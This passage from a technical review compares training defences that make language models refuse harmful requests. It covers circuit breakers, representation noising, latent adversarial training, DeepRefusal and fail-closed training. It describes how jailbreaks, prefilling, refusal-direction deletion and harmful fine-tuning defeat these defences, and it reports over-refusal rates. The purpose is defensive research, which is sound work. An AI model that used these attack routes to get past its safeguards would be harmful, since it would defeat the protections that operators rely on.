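| Training objective | CodeAttack | SCAV | FLRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safe direction | 0% | 7.88% | 2% |
| Only towards benign states | 53.46% | 8.84% | 92% |
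| Only away from harmful states | 13.26% | 72.11% | 80% |
| Safe answers replaced by refusals | 0% | 63.07% | 76% |
| No loss on the harmful tokens | 86.15% | 70.96% | 96% |
| No retain loss | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the safe answers with refusals left CodeAttack's success rate at zero but made the model easy to attack through its hidden states. Testing with CodeAttack alone would have missed this weakness. It probably arises because refusals are all alike, so the model can produce them with one simple signal that SCAV and FLRT can suppress. Safe answers that respond to the request vary more, so they should be harder to suppress all at once.

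Only pushing hidden states away from harmful ones gave results roughly similar to those of circuit breakers, which were better against CodeAttack but poor against SCAV and FLRT. The two losses differ in their details, so this isn't a controlled test of circuit breakers, but it suggests that moving the hidden state toward a useful state matters as much as moving it away from a harmful one.

The version without the retain loss blocked every attack because it could no longer write coherent text. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, fell from 29.57% to zero.

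The researchers also aimed FLRT at the layers that DeepAlign had trained, by making the malicious copy differ from the original only in those layers. The attack's success rate on Llama 3 stayed between 3% and 7%. This test was adaptive and ran for three hours per request, but the defence's own developers designed it, and the hidden-layer defences for image classifiers had also passed their developers' tests.

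In their final evaluation, Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to nine attacks and reported success rates that were near zero or minimal across several models. Wrongful refusals of difficult harmless requests fell by up to 3.5%, and performance on standard tasks dropped by less than 1%. In the earlier results, however, Llama 3 with DeepAlign still refused 81.50% of the harmless requests in the hard subset of OR-Bench, so the method had mostly avoided making wrongful refusals worse.

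### Training an explicit judgement of harm

Li and Kim (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* that in ordinary safety training, a model has to learn the distinction between harmful and harmless implicitly, and that learning tone, style and phrasing at the same time dilutes this distinction. They therefore make learning the distinction a separate task.

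Li and Kim add a special classification token at the start of the text, and a small classifier uses its final hidden state to label the request benign or malicious. A language model's first token normally can't receive information from later ones, so they change the attention rules. During fine-tuning, the classification token can attend to the request, and the answer tokens can attend to the classification token. The request tokens can't attend to the classification token, so it doesn't change how the model processes the request.

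The loss is the usual one on the answer plus a label loss:

L = L_answer + λ × L_label

The weight λ was small, 0.1 or 0.01, so that classification wouldn't dominate. The classifier reads the classification token's output, so the label loss isn't applied at an intermediate layer. But the answer tokens can attend to that token's states inside the network, and L_answer trains the model to refuse malicious requests. L_answer can therefore train the model to use the classification when it answers, which a label loss on a middle layer doesn't do by itself.

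To supplement that learned connection, Li and Kim's method recomputes the classification token at intervals as the model writes. If the request looked benign at first, the token attends only to the ten most recent tokens, so a harmless opening can't affect how later text is classified. When the label turns malicious and stays that way for a few checks, the software inserts an unfinished apology ending in "because", and the model continues with a reason. If the request looks malicious from the start, the response begins with the apology.

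Checking often at the start and less often later kept the overhead under a fifth of the tokens generated and gave almost as much protection as checking at every step.

Li and Kim trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 29,600 examples, half of them malicious. They also trained a version on the same examples with a loss on its output alone, which makes this comparison better controlled than most.

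| Attack | Output training only | With explicit signals |
|---|---|---|
| None (AdvBench) | 1.15% | 0.19% |
| Prefilling (AdvBench) | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Prefilling (HEx-PHI) | 92.73% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 41.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 13.08% | 0.77% |
| DeepInception | 38.0% | 2.0% |

The two models were almost equally safe without an attack, but their safety differed completely under prefilling. The method also worked on Mistral 7B, which was already instruction-tuned. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 92.12% to 0.4%, while general ability barely changed, with MMLU going from 59.1 to 58.2. DeepInception, which nests the request inside layers of fiction, still succeeded 10% of the time, down from 82%.

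Removing either the special attention rules or the inserted apology clearly weakened the defence. To isolate the learned connection, Li and Kim switched off the apology, asked a question about cooking, and injected the opening of an answer about killing someone. Attention to the classification token influenced what the model wrote next, and increasing its weight strengthened the effect. But they describe this influence as subtle and hard to control, which is why they added the rule.

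A classifier that checks every part of an answer may also interrupt harmless answers. Li and Kim measured safety only by attack success, so their results don't show how often this happens. However, frequent interruptions would probably have lowered the MT-Bench score by more than the drop from 7.56 to 7.38.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave out the inserted apology, because it is an instruction in the software that runs the model. This doesn't matter for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where the main question is whether an attacker can fool the classifier and obtain a harmful answer with the same input. Li and Kim argue that recomputing the token disrupts GCG, but standard GCG only searches for a suffix that makes the model begin a given harmful answer. An adaptive version would also require the suffix to keep the label benign. Liu and colleagues succeeded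 every time with that kind of search against a probe on a single layer.

### Recognition, the harmful path, or the link between recognition and refusal

| Method | What the loss rewards | What should stop a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | States on harmful text that no longer resemble the old ones | Later layers can't use the new states |
| DeepAlign | States that lead from a partly harmful answer to a safe one | The model changes course |
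| Explicit safety signals | A correct harm label, and answers that can draw on it | Attention to the label's states, and an inserted apology |

Circuit breakers supervise the hidden states that lead to a harmful answer, so the model doesn't need to get better at recognizing harm or to link that recognition to refusal. DeepAlign also supervises these states but steers them toward a new target, which made harmful and safe answers easier to tell apart. Li and Kim supervise the recognition of harm directly, then link it to refusal partly through training and partly by rule.

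These differences matter for the jailbreaks that *HARC* measured. In some, the model represents the harm in the prompt but doesn't refuse. Li and Kim's rule should handle these well, because a malicious label produces an apology whether or not the model's own refusal signal is active. Other jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal signals in the prompt, so a classifier may miss the request too. Circuit breakers, DeepAlign, and Li and Kim's repeated check can still act once harmful text appears in the answer. Much of the three methods' strength against prefilling comes from this continued action during the answer, which is a gain in token depth and doesn't require many layers.

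The three can't be ranked by their published success rates, because the attacks were judged differently. Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier and checked its verdicts by hand, while Li and Kim had GPT-4 review the answers a first classifier had flagged. The judging method can greatly change the measured rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in less common languages were counted as successful 96.0% of the time when a keyword search judged the answers and 2.7% when a language model did. A keyword search would be especially misleading for circuit breakers, because the garbled text they produce contains no apology and would count as a successful attack.

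A more recent proposal trains the link itself. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) gives a reasoning model two safety scores between 0 and 1. One, p_z, comes from a classifier on its final hidden state, and the other, p_y, from a separate evaluator that reads its answer. The model earns a reward for agreement:

R = 1 − |p_z − p_y|

If the hidden state scores 0.2 and the answer scores 0.9, the reward is only 0.3. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this reward rules out a model whose answers look safe while its hidden states score as unsafe. However, two scores of 0.1 earn the same full reward of 1 as two scores of 0.9, so training also needs a separate reward for safe answers. The proof also covers only the classifier's score, which a model might learn to raise without changing its underlying reasoning.

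## What happens when the safety objective reaches every layer?

Circuit breakers apply their loss at two layers. Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues published the same year, applies two losses at every layer. It also addresses a different threat, harmful fine-tuning of a released model. Developers can't intervene once the weights are public, so they have to train the model before release in a way that makes this fine-tuning slow and expensive.

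### Three losses

Each training example pairs a harmful question with two answers, one harmful and one safe. The total loss is

L = L_stability + β × mean(L_noise) − α × log(mean(L_ascent))

where the means run over all the layers.

L_stability is the ordinary next-token loss on the question with its safe answer, which preserves the model's normal behaviour. L_ascent is the next-token loss on the harmful answer, and the minus sign means that training raises it. Like LayerSkip, the method applies the output head at every layer, but it trains each layer to predict the harmful answer badly. L_ascent can grow without limit, and the logarithm keeps it from dominating the total. For example, raising it from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising it from 4 to 8.

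L_noise pushes the vectors for harmful text towards random noise. At each layer, it compares a set of these vectors, a, with a set of random vectors, n, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 × mean k(a, n)

Here k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Suppose the harmful vectors cluster tightly, with an average similarity of 0.8, while the random vectors have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another and 0.1 to the harmful ones. The result is 0.8 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.9. If training scatters the harmful vectors until all three averages are 0.3, the result is zero.

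Both layer-wise losses use the output of a layer's small network before the layer adds it to the residual stream. After the addition, each hidden state closely resembles the one below it, so with label losses on the residual stream, a change at one layer could automatically satisfy the losses above it. A change doesn't automatically do this when the losses use the output from before the addition.

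### Why a loss at the output can leave harm intact below

Rosati and colleagues treat the model as a chain in which the input X determines the internal representation Z, and Z determines the output Y. Each step can lose information about the input but can't add any, so

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

A model can therefore give a harmless output while its hidden states still contain all the information needed for the harmful answer. Suppose layer 20 computes the correct next word of a set of dangerous instructions, and the last layer subtracts a large number from that word's score. The output loss is low, but an attacker only has to train away the subtraction to get the instructions back.

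To test this, the researchers trained a comparison model with the stability loss and an ascent loss at the output only. They then compared the weights of this model and the noised model, layer by layer, with those of a harmfully fine-tuned model. The output-only model differed from the harmfully fine-tuned model mostly in the last layers, while the noised model's differences were spread more evenly across layers.

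### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 samples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. They used three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new harmful questions from 0 to 1, and they averaged these scores to get a harm score.

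After the attacks, the original model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the noised model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Training the original model on 10,000 more refusals gave no protection, with scores of at least 0.74 after every attack. The output-only ascent loss helped a little against the weakest attack (0.26) but failed against the stronger ones (up to 0.77).

The noised model kept its general abilities, with MMLU falling only from 46% to 45%, and it learned harmless tasks as well as the original. The main tests favoured the defence because it trained on the same samples as the attacker. But when the researchers withheld five categories of harm from the defence and attacked with those, the scores stayed at or below 0.14.

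### Which layers have to change?

To test whether the defence depends on depth, the researchers repeated the training with some layers frozen, so that their weights couldn't change. They then reran the attacks.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 samples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 samples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 samples, rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
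| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing the top 12 layers made almost no difference, while freezing the bottom ones removed all the protection. After the weakest attack, the model with frozen bottom layers was more harmful than the undefended one, at 0.73 compared with 0.47. Rosati and colleagues conclude that an effective defence has to be deep. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks and defences, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also conclude that removing harmful information has to start in the lower layers.

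But the experiment only varied which weights could change, and kept the losses at every layer throughout. Gradients flow backwards, so a loss at layer 31 or at the output also reaches layers 0 to 10 and could in principle produce the changes that matter there. The results show that the early weights have to change, but not that the early layers need their own loss.

Two results in the table are hard to reconcile. Freezing only the last layer gave a score of 0.67 after 10,000 samples, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. If the defence depended on changing the last layer, it should have failed in both cases. The difference is most likely due to chance, because the method is very sensitive to the random seed. With three seeds, the complete defence scored 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 after the strongest of the six attacks.

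Variation between seeds probably doesn't explain the failure with layers 0 to 10 frozen. In the attack with 1,000 samples at the middle learning rate, all three seeds scored between 0.09 and 0.12, far below the 0.72 with those layers frozen and the 0.56 with layers 10 to 20 frozen. Three seeds is a small sample, but the early layers do seem to be important.

### Where does the loss have to be?

Rosati and colleagues also removed parts of the loss while leaving all the weights trainable. This tests the placement of the losses more directly than freezing weights does. The table combines these results with those of the output-only model.

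| Version of the defence | 1,000 samples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 samples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 samples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Complete method | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Ascent at every layer, no noise | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Ascent at the output only, no noise | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Noise, without layer-wise ascent | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Noise, without any ascent | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

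The two versions without noise come close to a fair comparison of one depth with all depths. Applying the ascent loss at every layer protected much better against the two weaker attacks, but only slightly better against the strongest. Adding the noise loss reduced the score under the strongest attack from 0.71 to 0.12.

The noise that gives the method its name did not protect the model by itself. Without any ascent, the model was easier to corrupt than the undefended one. The defence therefore seems to depend on the layer-wise prediction loss.

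These scores favour the complete method, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best for it and the reduced versions may have needed different ones. The settings had a large effect, since doubling the defence's learning rate, or training it for two passes through the data instead of one, raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to more than 0.7.

### Did the defence remove information about harm?

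The researchers applied the output head at each layer of the defended models and measured the probability of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The output-only loss made harmful text less likely mainly near the last layer, while representation noising made it less likely at nearly every layer.

This confirms that training changed all the layers, but it is weak evidence that the information is gone, because the layer-wise ascent loss had trained the model on almost exactly this measure.

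The second test used linear probes, which the defence had not trained against. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to classify a question and its answer as harmful or harmless. In an early version of the defence, with β = 4, the probes were significantly less accurate than in the original model. In the main version, with β = 0.001, their average accuracy was 0.003 lower than in the original model, a difference that could be due to chance.

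The early version was also the weaker defence, scoring 0.65 after the strongest attack compared with 0.12 for the main version. So of these two models, the one that had lost more readable information about harm was easier to retrain. This agrees with the same first author's later argument that removing information doesn't guarantee resistance.

The probe and the attack depend on different information, though. Labelling a text as harmful takes one bit and writing useful instructions takes hundreds, so a model could lose much of what it needs for the instructions and still represent the label. Successful noising could even make the label easier to detect, because if only harmful text produces noise-like vectors, the probe can use the noise to identify it.

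### What makes a model hard to retrain?

Since the main version kept most of its readable harm information, its resistance may come from how the loss changes as an attacker adjusts the weights. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, analyse this directly. If the attacker changes the weights by a small step of length ρ in the best direction, the loss on harmful text falls by about

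ρ × ‖∇L‖

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. With ρ = 0.01, a gradient of length 5 lowers the loss by 0.05 per step, while one of length 0.5 lowers it by only 0.005. A good defence should therefore leave the model on a plateau, where the loss on harmful text is high but the gradient is small.

Rosati and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their theory of representation noising. They argue that raising the loss on harmful text also makes its gradient larger, which they count as an obstacle for the attacker. Both derivations rest on strong simplifications. Nguyen and colleagues assume a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which language models don't have, while Rosati and colleagues leave out terms that they acknowledge could matter. But small training steps generally reduce the loss faster where the gradient is larger, so Rosati and colleagues' theory probably doesn't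 explain why noising works.

### Limits of the defence

A stronger attack defeats the defence. When Rosati and colleagues raised the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 samples, the harm score reached 0.74. Two passes through 10,000 samples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ also defeated it.

The defence also fails when the attack uses a different set of harmful examples. The researchers trained it on BeaverTails and then attacked it with 100 examples based on HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful questions. The score rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 when the same kind of attack used BeaverTails samples. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered the score to 0.01. In another test, the attackers trained the model to continue toxic text. Against the weakest version of this attack, a model defended with BeaverTails had a higher toxicity score (0.63) than the undefended model (0.40).

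The defence covered new categories of harm from BeaverTails but failed on similar questions from elsewhere, which suggests it didn't rely on a general representation of harm. It may have depended on features specific to BeaverTails, such as the style of its answers.

Representation noising also gave no clear protection against jailbreaks. On 64 harmful requests, GCG's success rate fell from 11% to 5%, a difference of about four requests that could easily be chance. The other attacks tested had already failed against the original model. The defended model also fully answered fewer harmless questions that sounded dangerous (71%, down from 88%), mostly because it gave more partial refusals, such as an answer with an added ethical objection. The losses at every layer therefore improved tamper resistance under some conditions but did not make refusal clearly harder to bypass with a prompt.

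The low scores on other models also need careful interpretation, because some defended models in the Qwen family produced broken text after an attack, such as "corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". This still denies the attacker a useful answer, but the model has broken down rather than refused.

Later work has found mixed results. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 4% to 53% on a noised 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 1% to 8% on a noised 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

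Li and colleagues say the method's main weaknesses include its sensitivity to settings and its failure on new data. They also cite evidence that current evaluations overestimate how well such defences work, and that attackers can do serious damage by using reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers.

### Erasing harm and recognising it

A model that can't represent harmful content would be hard to retrain for harmful purposes, but it would also struggle to recognise a harmful request. Representation noising addresses this conflict by applying its noise and ascent losses to the tokens of the harmful answer but not the question, so the model can still understand what a user is asking and decline.

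When the researchers removed this exception, the results became erratic. After attacks with 1,000 samples, the harm score was 0.04 at the lowest learning rate, 0.67 at the middle one and 0.09 at the highest. They attribute this to contradictory gradients, which arise because the same question tokens appear with both the harmful answer and the safe one. The stability loss trains the model to use those tokens, while the other two losses train it to lose the information in them.

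Dividing the text doesn't fully remove the conflict. DeepAlign and Li and Kim's repeated check both depend on the model recognising harm in its own partly written answer, but noising disrupts the tokens of that answer. A developer who combined the methods would have to preserve the label that marks an answer as harmful while destroying the details needed to continue it. The probe results suggest this is possible, since the main version of noising hardly affected the label. But nobody has shown that such a model would use the label to refuse.

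The conflict also depends on the attacker. If attackers can only send prompts, they can't retrain the model, so the developer has good reason to keep the information the model uses to recognise harm. The case for erasing harmful abilities is stronger when attackers have the weights, because they can then train away refusals even if the model recognises harm perfectly.

### Training a model to be safe at each exit

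In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) studied models that accept both images and text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them for the language model, which reads them together with the user's text. LLaVA-1.5, their main test model, has a 24-layer encoder and normally uses the vectors from its second-to-last layer.

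Using an earlier layer saves computation, but it can make the model unsafe. In one example, Bachu and colleagues combined a harmless picture with a request for bomb-making instructions. LLaVA-1.5 refused when it used the normal layer but complied when it used layer 9 or 15, even though the text contained the same evidence of harm each time. They explain that the language model had learned to be safe only with vectors from the normal layer, and that vectors from other layers fall outside its training.

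Their remedy, layer-wise PPO, trains the language model on vectors from one chosen exit layer. The language model writes an answer, and a separate reward model scores it according to human preferences. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point:

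reward = score − η × (distance from the original model)

The image encoder and the projector stay frozen, so this training doesn't improve how the encoder represents harm. The objective still scores only the final answer, but each exit gives the language model a different internal input to handle safely.

The table shows the attack success rate on 100 combinations of harmful text and harmless images, averaged over groups of exit layers. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers, and three volunteers separately judged a sample of them.

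| Exit layers | Llama Guard, before | Llama Guard, after | Volunteers, before | Volunteers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 45.2% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 47.5% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 66.0% | 12.7% |

Training helped at every depth. Llama Guard rated the earliest exits the most harmful, but the volunteers rated them the least harmful. These exits sometimes produced incoherent answers, or answers that agreed to help without giving any instructions, such as "Yes, I can make a bomb using common household items", which Llama Guard would flag. The volunteers' ratings are more convincing, and they suggest that the most serious risk came from later exits, where the model could still write a useful answer.

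Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers helped less than layer-wise PPO. It reduced Llama Guard's average rate from 64.6% to 55.1%, while PPO reduced it to 38.0%. PPO helped more on new requests from the same collection as the training requests, where the average fell from 50.6% to 10.5%, than on requests from another benchmark, where it fell from 62.7% to 42.4%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images changed by less than one percentage point, and refusals of harmless requests didn't increase overall.

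These results show that safety learned with one layer's vectors may not transfer to another's. They don't show how far layer-wise PPO transfers, because Bachu and colleagues did not train at one exit and test at another. Training at layer 15 might also protect layer 16, or it might weaken safety at the normal layer. The researchers left training for all exits at once to future work, partly because they expected it to weaken protection at individual layers.

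### How few studies compare one layer with all of them

Few studies compare a safety loss at one layer with the same loss at every layer under equal conditions. The comparison of ascent losses with and without layer-wise placement comes close, but it involves only one model and probably one run of each version.

Another comparison, however, favours targeting selected layers over targeting every layer. Vaccine, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, disturbs the hidden states at every layer during safety training and teaches the model to remain safe despite the disturbance. A later version, T-Vaccine, does this only at the layers where harmful examples produce the largest gradients. Li and colleagues report that T-Vaccine used less memory and gave better protection than Vaccine. They suggest that disturbing every layer interferes with some that have little to do with safety.

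Choosing layers carefully may therefore work better than applying the objective to every layer, at least for that kind of training. Hossain and colleagues included T-Vaccine in TamperBench but left out both Vaccine and representation noising, so their benchmark can't show whether this is true.

A fair test would also have to keep the total weight of the safety losses constant. Otherwise, any improvement seen after adding layers could be due to the extra weight alone. Representation noising keeps the total constant by averaging its losses over the layers. Each version in the test would also need its own tuned settings and several random seeds.

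## Does training a model to refuse under internal disturbance spread refusal more widely?

Developers can also shape the hidden layers by disturbing the hidden states during training while computing the loss only at the output. The model then has to refuse even when one of its internal signals is damaged. Vaccine uses this idea to defend against harmful fine-tuning, and other methods use it to defend against jailbreaks and attackers who delete the refusal direction.

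There is some reason to expect that training a model to refuse under internal disturbance spreads refusal more widely. A model can satisfy a label loss at layer 20 by copying up a signal from layer 3. If training damages that signal on the way, the model may develop another route to refusal. But it could instead make the one signal strong enough to survive the damage, or move it somewhere the disturbance doesn't reach. All three outcomes can lower the success rate of jailbreaks, so researchers have to delete signals in the finished model to tell them apart.

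### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, train a model against an adversary that alters its hidden states, or "latents". The general form of the problem is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), r) ]

Here f is the part of the model below the disturbance, g is the part above it, θ is the weights, and L is the usual loss for answering the harmful request x with the refusal r. The adversary first searches for the disturbance δ, no longer than ε, that raises this loss the most. Training then adjusts θ so that the model refuses despite δ. The adversary uses projected gradient descent, as in the attacks on image classifiers, but changes hidden states instead of pixels.

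Sheshadri and colleagues also give the adversary a target, so it pushes the model toward a particular harmful answer as well as away from the refusal. Without a target, the method worked about as well against some attacks but much worse against others.

In 32-layer Llama models, the adversary disturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of the disturbance at each layer. The researchers found that disturbing several layers usually worked better than disturbing one, and they adopted four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. The adversary disturbs only the request's tokens, because the adversary and the model train on different answers.

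The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy on MMLU in the last row.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The model trained under disturbance resisted every attack better, but its training took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. The training also disturbed the vectors that enter the first layer, so the hidden-layer disturbances may not account for all of the improvement.

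### More varied disturbances

An adversary with a fixed harmful target tends to produce the same kind of failure each time, whereas real jailbreaks can make a model role-play, write code or switch languages. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the target. Its adversary learns 64 disturbances at layer 10 and scores each by how far it moves the hidden states at layer 20, averaged over a batch of harmful requests.

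The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the adversary maximises the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values. This favours large shifts that point in different directions. For two shifts of length 5, the nuclear norm is about 7.1 if they point the same way and 10 if they are at right angles.

This objective makes no reference to harm, but in one run the share of disturbed outputs that were harmful rose from 17% to about 70% within ten steps, and different disturbances produced different kinds of answer. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under these disturbances, while answering harmless ones as the original model would.

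The next table compares this method with targeted latent adversarial training. The attack score measures how fully the model complied, from 0 to 100, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that the model refused.

| Model | Training | Attack score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5% |
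| Qwen2.5 7B | Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Targeted | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Targeted | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% |

The target-free models were safer and refused fewer harmless requests than the targeted ones, but still refused about two to three times as many as the original models. On Llama 3, roughly two-thirds of the improvement over targeted training came from one attack that disguises requests as code.

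Chen and colleagues attribute the gains more to the variety of disturbances than to their number. In a test with 512 disturbances, training on the 64 most dissimilar ones worked as well as training on all of them, and both worked better than training on a single targeted disturbance. However, they didn't try 64 similar disturbances, so the improvement from one to 64 could be partly due to the number. They also acknowledge that adding vectors to hidden states reaches only states near the model's usual ones, and real jailbreaks may lead further away.

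### A stronger signal or more signals?

A model can withstand a limited disturbance without spreading refusal more widely. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above zero. A harmful request produces a signal of 1.5, and the adversary can lower it by 2, so the model complies. Training could fix this by adding a second signal or by raising the first one to 3. In the second case, the adversary would fail, but an attacker who deletes the refusal direction would still remove the whole signal.

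Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, deleted the refusal direction from a version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training. The model then gave harmful answers 91.0% of the time, almost as often as the original model did after the same deletion (92.5%). When Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, latent adversarial training lowered the rate from 92.0% to 51.5% on Llama 3 and from 60% to zero on Gemma 2 9B. Latent adversarial training can therefore make refusal less dependent on one direction, but not reliably.

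### Deleting the refusal direction at random

In DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues train the model while deleting its refusal direction at random positions. They calculate a single direction before training starts. During training, they randomly select each layer with probability p, then each token within the selected layers with the same probability, and delete the direction at those positions. When p is 0.5, this affects a quarter of all positions on average. The loss is the ordinary one on the answer.

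Deleting a direction at layer 20 removes everything the lower layers added along it. The model can then refuse only if the higher layers rebuild the signal or use a different one.

The training data also includes harmful answers that turn into refusals after 20 to 25 tokens, to protect against prefilling. The whole run took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

On Llama 3, attack success rates fell from 87.1% to 0.2% for CodeAttack, from 24% to 2% for GCG, and from 86.8% to 0.4% for prefilling. The method was less consistent on other models. On Mistral 7B, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% with circuit breakers.

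The most informative results come from varying p on Llama 3. Xie and colleagues deleted either the original model's refusal direction or one they calculated from the trained model.

| p | Original direction deleted | New direction deleted | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0% | 40.5% |
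| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model looked robust to an attacker who deleted the old direction, but deleting the new one succeeded 73.5% of the time, so training had mostly moved refusal rather than spread it. Llama 2 showed the same pattern even at p = 0.5, where deleting the old direction never succeeded but deleting the new one succeeded 36.9% of the time.

At p = 0.5 and above, Llama 3 kept refusing after either deletion, which is better evidence that refusal no longer depended on one direction. But over-refusal also rose, from 20.0% without deletion to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1, on 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 as the best compromise.

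Coalson and Hong found less protection when they tested DeepRefusal on Llama 3. Attacks that deleted a direction calculated from average hidden states succeeded 16.0% of the time, and attacks that deleted one found by gradient search succeeded 37.5%. A defence that resists one way of estimating the direction can apparently remain vulnerable to another.

DeepRefusal also shows that layer depth and token depth need separate training. When the model was trained with deletion but without the examples that turn into refusals, it resisted deletion attacks completely, but prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time. When it was trained with those examples but without deletion, prefilling attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time and deletion attacks 77.7%.

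### Training new refusal mechanisms one after another

DeepRefusal deletes the same direction throughout training, so the model can settle on one replacement. Coalson and Hong try to prevent this by deleting the replacements too. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from traditional systems, in which a partial failure should lead to denial instead of access. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Search for a direction that triggers refusal when added to the hidden states and prevents it when deleted.
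2. Add this direction to a list of all those found so far.
3. Delete every direction on the list, at all layers and tokens, while training the model to refuse harmful requests. On harmless requests, delete nothing and keep the model's predictions close to the original's.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

The deletion turns a hidden state h into h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions. For example, suppose the search in three dimensions has found (1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 0). The state (3, 4, 7) becomes (0, 0, 7), so the model can use only the third number to refuse.

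Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on each of five models and kept the version that did best on a separate set of requests. On Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round. Training on the model's own answers also helped, because refusals written by another model introduced differences in style and left the trained model easier to attack.

Across the five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed training, 3.3% with DeepRefusal and 2.1% with latent adversarial training. The difference between fail-closed and latent adversarial training was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), so deliberately building new mechanisms was not clearly better against these jailbreaks than disturbing hidden states in general. The difference in helpfulness was larger. The fail-closed models answered 88.5%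 of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% after latent adversarial training. Part of this difference may come from the training data, which included 200 borderline requests from one of the two benchmarks used to measure helpfulness.

### Do the mechanisms fail independently?

Extra refusal mechanisms help only if they don't always fail together. Suppose a model has three, and a jailbreak disables each one 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a single cause disables all three, they fail together 20% of the time, and the second and third mechanisms add no protection.

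Even a partly shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit. If a shared cause disables all three mechanisms 10% of the time, and separate causes raise each one's total failure rate to 20%, all three still fail together about 10% of the time.

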